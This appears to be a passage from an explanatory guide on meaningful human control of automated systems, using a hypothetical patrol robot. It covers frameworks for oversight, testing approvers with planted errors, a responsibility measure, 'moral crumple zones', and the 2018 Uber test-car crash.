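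*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) derives nine principles from research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare. It distinguishes "proximal" control, by people close to the system while it operates, from "distal" control, by people who influence it from further away, such as designers and regulators. The table applies the principles to the patrol robot as questions, each with an answer that should worry the assessor.

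| Principle | Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distal and proximal control | Who can change what the robot does tonight, and who decided what it does every night? | Everyone names the guard |
| Tracing | Who understands how the robot fails and accepts responsibility for it? | The engineers understand it, but only the guard accepts responsibility |
| Tracking | Does the robot behave differently when the relevant reasons change? | It asks to force a door for a television as readily as for a person |
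| Integrated system | Has anyone tested the robot, the guard and the radio link together? | Each passed a separate test |
| Design and evaluation | Did the firm set a standard of control before deployment, and does it still check it? | Nobody has checked since the launch |
| Updating | Who corrects the robot or retrains the guard after a mistake? | The supplier changes the software without telling the guards |
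| Broad involvement | Did tenants and guards help decide what the robot may do? | Tenants found out when it broke a door |
| Joint control | Do the guard and the robot have clear roles at each stage? | Both can steer, and neither has priority |
| Redundancy | What stops a bad action if the guard misses it? | Nothing |

Calvert says redundancy is not yet part of the theory of meaningful human control, but adds it to the principles because a failure in a safety-critical system can be catastrophic. That risk is a good reason not to rely on an approver alone. Calvert offers the principles as guidance, and researchers are still working on ways to measure control, so an assessor can't add up the nine answers to get a score.

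Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper with the same title as Zgonnikov and Siebert's encyclopedia entry, propose four properties. An assessor can check each of them on real cases:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain". Engineers already specify the conditions in which a system can work, such as the kinds of road an automated car can handle. This property adds the situations in which it ought to work. The assessor can ask for a list of things the robot could do but must not, then check whether the software enforces it.
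- The person and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the software is in control while the software assumes the driver is. The assessor can ask the guard, in the middle of a request, what the robot will do if nobody answers, and compare the reply with its settings.
- Nobody has more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A manager may have the final say on hiring but lose the ability to use it by merely signing off the software's recommendations. The assessor can have the guard refuse a request, to see whether the robot really stops and whether anyone complains.
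- Every action links back to people who knew they were responsible for it. The assessor can pick ten forced doors and try to name who set the trigger, who set the time limit and who approved each entry.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the last property is stricter than the tracing condition, because it requires links that someone can inspect. They also warn against treating the moral domain as pass or fail, since people disagree about what a system ought to do.

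### What the log can show

Refusal rates are easy to collect but, as with the guard who said yes 100 times in a row, they mean little unless the assessor also knows how often the system is wrong. To find out, someone has to review a random sample of requests with more time and information than the approver had.

Suppose the review finds that 2% of the requests were mistaken and the guard refused 0.1%. Even if every refusal was right, the guard caught only 5% of the mistakes. A refusal rate above the error rate is much weaker evidence. A guard who refuses 3% of requests may be catching every mistake, or may be refusing at random and catching about 3% of the mistakes. The assessor has to review some of the refusals to find out which.

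The time per decision has a similar weakness. At four words a second, a 100-word request takes 25 seconds to read, so a guard who answers in 3 seconds can't have read it. But a guard who takes 40 seconds may have been doing something else. Comparing times for different requests helps. If the guard spends the same 8 seconds on a routine request as on an alarming one, the contents probably aren't affecting the answer.

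Neither figure is much use as a target, because guards can refuse harmless requests to meet a 5% quota and can wait the required 20 seconds without reviewing the request.

### Planting errors

The assessor can test control more directly by mixing in requests they know to be wrong. Anthropic did this when it showed its paid testers a dangerous command. For the patrol robot, the assessor could attach a recording of a television to a request to force a door.

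If the guard approves a planted request, the system must not act on it, so the assessor has to disconnect that request from the robot's motors beforehand. An army should plant errors only in exercises, because a live system might act on a false target. A careful approver must also be able to find the error on the screen in the time allowed. If nobody could find it, the result is evidence about the request rather than the guard.

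If the guard catches all 30 planted errors, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 10%, because a guard with a 10% miss rate would have only about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of a perfect score. After *n* planted errors with none missed, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. A limit below 5% therefore requires about 60 planted errors with none missed, and a limit below 1% requires about 300. If the guard misses 3 out of 30, the limit rises to 24%.

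The test therefore exposes careless guards quickly but takes a long time to show that a guard is very good at catching errors. A guard who misses half of all errors will almost certainly miss at least one of the first ten. The assessor also has to test each guard separately, with enough errors for each. If ten guards get three errors each, a guard who misses half of all errors still has a 1 in 8 chance of catching all three.

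Planting errors too often inflates the result, because people watch a machine more closely when it often fails. If 1 real request in 1,000 is mistaken and the assessor plants an error in 1 out of 20, the guard sees about fifty times as many mistakes as usual. Planting 1 in 200 would be more realistic, but 30 errors would then take 6,000 requests, and the patrol robot makes about 50 requests a year. For a system that makes so few requests, the firm has to run drills and assume that guards do worse on an ordinary night.

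A guard who refuses everything also catches all 30 errors, so the assessor needs to include some requests that are known to be sound. With both kinds of request, the assessor can estimate *d*, the chance that the guard refuses a wrong action, and *f*, the chance that the guard refuses a right one. A designer needs both estimates to work out whether asking is worthwhile.

To test separately whether the robot asks when it should, the assessor can stage events that ought to trigger a request, such as a faint recorded voice behind a locked door. If the robot asks in 80% of these cases and the guard answers correctly in 90% of those, the arrangement works in only 72% of the staged cases.

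### Measuring what the approver adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a single number for how much a person contributes to what a system does. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A yes-or-no outcome that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain in advance has an entropy of 0. For a machine that makes a recommendation and a person who decides, the measure is:

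responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system carries out, and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty left once the output is known. The person scores 0 if the output fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the output.

Suppose a machine recommends an attack in half of all cases and advises against it in the other half. An approver who departs from its advice 5% of the time, equally often in both directions, leaves this much uncertainty:

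H(Z | Y) = −0.05 · log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

H(Z) is 1 here, so the approver scores 0.29. Other approvers of the same machine would score as follows:

| Approver | Score |
|---|---|
| Never departs from the machine's advice | 0 |
| Corrects every mistake of a machine that is 99% accurate, and changes nothing else | 0.08 |
| Departs from the advice 5% of the time | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |

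The score measures influence rather than the quality of decisions, since the coin-tosser gets the top score and the perfect supervisor comes close to the bottom. A low score may mean that the approver follows the machine blindly or that the machine rarely needs correcting. Planting errors can help show which is true.

The measure needs care with re-consent requests, because the machine always proposes to act. If its output never varies, knowing that output removes no uncertainty about the approver's decision, so an approver who refuses one request in 1,000 at random scores 1. The full version of the formula avoids this by counting everything the machine observed and inferred as part of its output. An assessor could at least include the machine's stated confidence, or the cases in which it decided not to propose anything.

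Douer and Meyer tried the measure on a mathematical model of a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. The model's operator is perfectly rational and combines the machine's classification with separate observations. When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's score fell below 0.2. With a machine three times as good, the score was under 0.1 if the operator and the designers agreed about how bad each kind of mistake was, and between 0.4 and 0.5 if they disagreed strongly. An operator who cares far more than the designers about sparing civilians has a reason to overrule even a machine with better sensors.

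The model ignores time, so an operator who must approve each attack can get the same score as one who only has to stop it. It therefore doesn't capture the main difference between asking for consent again and allowing a veto. The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't establish who is to blame for a particular one. It is most useful as a warning. Douer and Meyer think that if an approver's score is close to 0, holding the approver responsible for the outcome may expose that person to "unjustified legal liability".

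### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology instead. Elish writes about how the public and the press see accidents, not about legal liability, but thinks these perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

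One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers attributed to human error. The operators had shut off emergency cooling water. But no instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about problems with a pipe that clogged.

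Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen showed the technician that the dose hadn't been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the case before it became public. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news immediately and they could see that something was wrong.

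Certification can also push blame towards the operator. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot can't cope in that time, the failure counts as the pilot's alone. A time limit on a re-consent request could have the same effect, because the system would count as working correctly once it had asked.

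In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal, which amounts to asking them to consent again. Elon Musk said at the time that drivers could not yet "abdicate responsibility". Requiring the signal may make driving safer if the driver checks the next lane. It also produces a record that the driver agreed, even if they didn't check.

### The Uber crash

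On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. This was supervision, not re-consent, since the design relied on Vasquez to notice danger unprompted. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events:

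| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a curve, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes for a second, partly so that the operator can take over |
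| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez begins to steer away |

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators had encountered people doing so. After the one-second delay, the system was designed to use emergency braking only if that could prevent the crash altogether.

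An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and the NTSB concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or soften the impact. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, but her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

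The NTSB also listed Uber's weak safety practices as contributing to the crash. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the collision, because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The research on automation that the NTSB cites gave Uber reason to expect that an operator's attention would slip.

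Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, the prosecutor of a neighbouring county, decided whether to charge Uber because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before. Polk (2019) explained this in a letter of 4 March 2019 and found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

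Elish, who wrote before the final report came out, uses the crash as an example of a moral crumple zone, but the example fits only partly. Vasquez had some control, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road. But other people's decisions made her failure more likely and more deadly. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). If so, better engineering could have saved Herzberg even with a distracted operator.

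### When a yes makes the approver responsible

If the car had asked "Continue?" and Vasquez had pressed "yes" without looking up, the record would have looked worse for her, but her answer would not have improved Uber's decisions.

Douer and Meyer describe an older model of causal responsibility for single events. It gives each person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that person's choice decisive. If the system needs the approver's yes, the choice is already decisive, so *N* is 0 and the approver scores 1. When two approvers both say yes, each scores ½ if either could have authorised the action alone, and 1 if the system needed both. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so an approver's required yes takes no responsibility away from anyone else. An engineer whose mistake was also decisive scores 1 as well.

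Causing an outcome isn't enough to deserve blame for it, though. Imagine that the patrol robot mistakes a television for a person in trouble, the guard says yes, and the door injures a tenant. The log looks the same in each of these versions:

- The guard knows about the problem with televisions and has time to play the recording, but doesn't bother. The guard is to blame for a careless answer.
- The engineers know about the problem but have never told the guard. They bear most of the blame, because the guard had no reason to doubt the request.
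- The guard knows about the problem but has 40 other requests waiting, and the manager has ignored complaints about the workload. The manager is at least as much to blame as the guard.

A person is fully responsible for a careless approval only if they knew how the system tends to fail, could have found the mistake in the time available, and were free to refuse. If any of these conditions was not met, investigators should find out who was responsible for meeting it. If they look only at the person who gave the approval, others who share responsibility will not be held to account.

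Better records make it harder to shift blame onto the approver. An organisation should log the approver's answers, along with who decided what triggers a request, how long the approver has to respond, what happens if they don't, and how many staff are assigned, and what those people knew. It should also log test results. A commander who has read that approvers miss half of all planted errors, and who changes nothing, can't convincingly use an approver's consent as a defence after a bad strike. Because test results can be used against them in this way, organisations have a reason to avoid testing, so a regulator or customer may have to insist on it.

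### Signs that approval has become a formality

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars and limited driving to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. An outside review recommended unannounced checks. The NTSB thought these changes "begin to address" the lack of oversight. Approvers need similar measures, depending on what has gone wrong:

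| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Approvers refuse far fewer requests than later reviews find to be mistaken | Send fewer requests, and cut the kinds that are nearly always sound |
| Approvers answer faster than anyone could read the request | Shorten the request and reduce the workload, since a forced delay alone doesn't make people read |
| Approvers miss more planted errors late in a shift | Shorten the shift or rotate the work |
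| The machine's stated confidence is enough to predict the answer | Give approvers information from another source, and ask for their view before showing the machine's |
| Approvers can't describe how the system usually fails | Train them on real failures, and test them before they approve anything |
| The system carries out a refused action anyway, or keeps asking | Make refusals binding, and record the name of anyone who overrides one |
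| Approvers must explain a refusal but not an approval | Require the same explanation for both |
| Supervisors never look at the recordings | Make unannounced checks, and report the results to someone outside the team |
| After an accident, only the approver faces an inquiry | Investigate the choice of trigger, time limit and staffing as well |

If approvers still miss planted errors after these changes, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.
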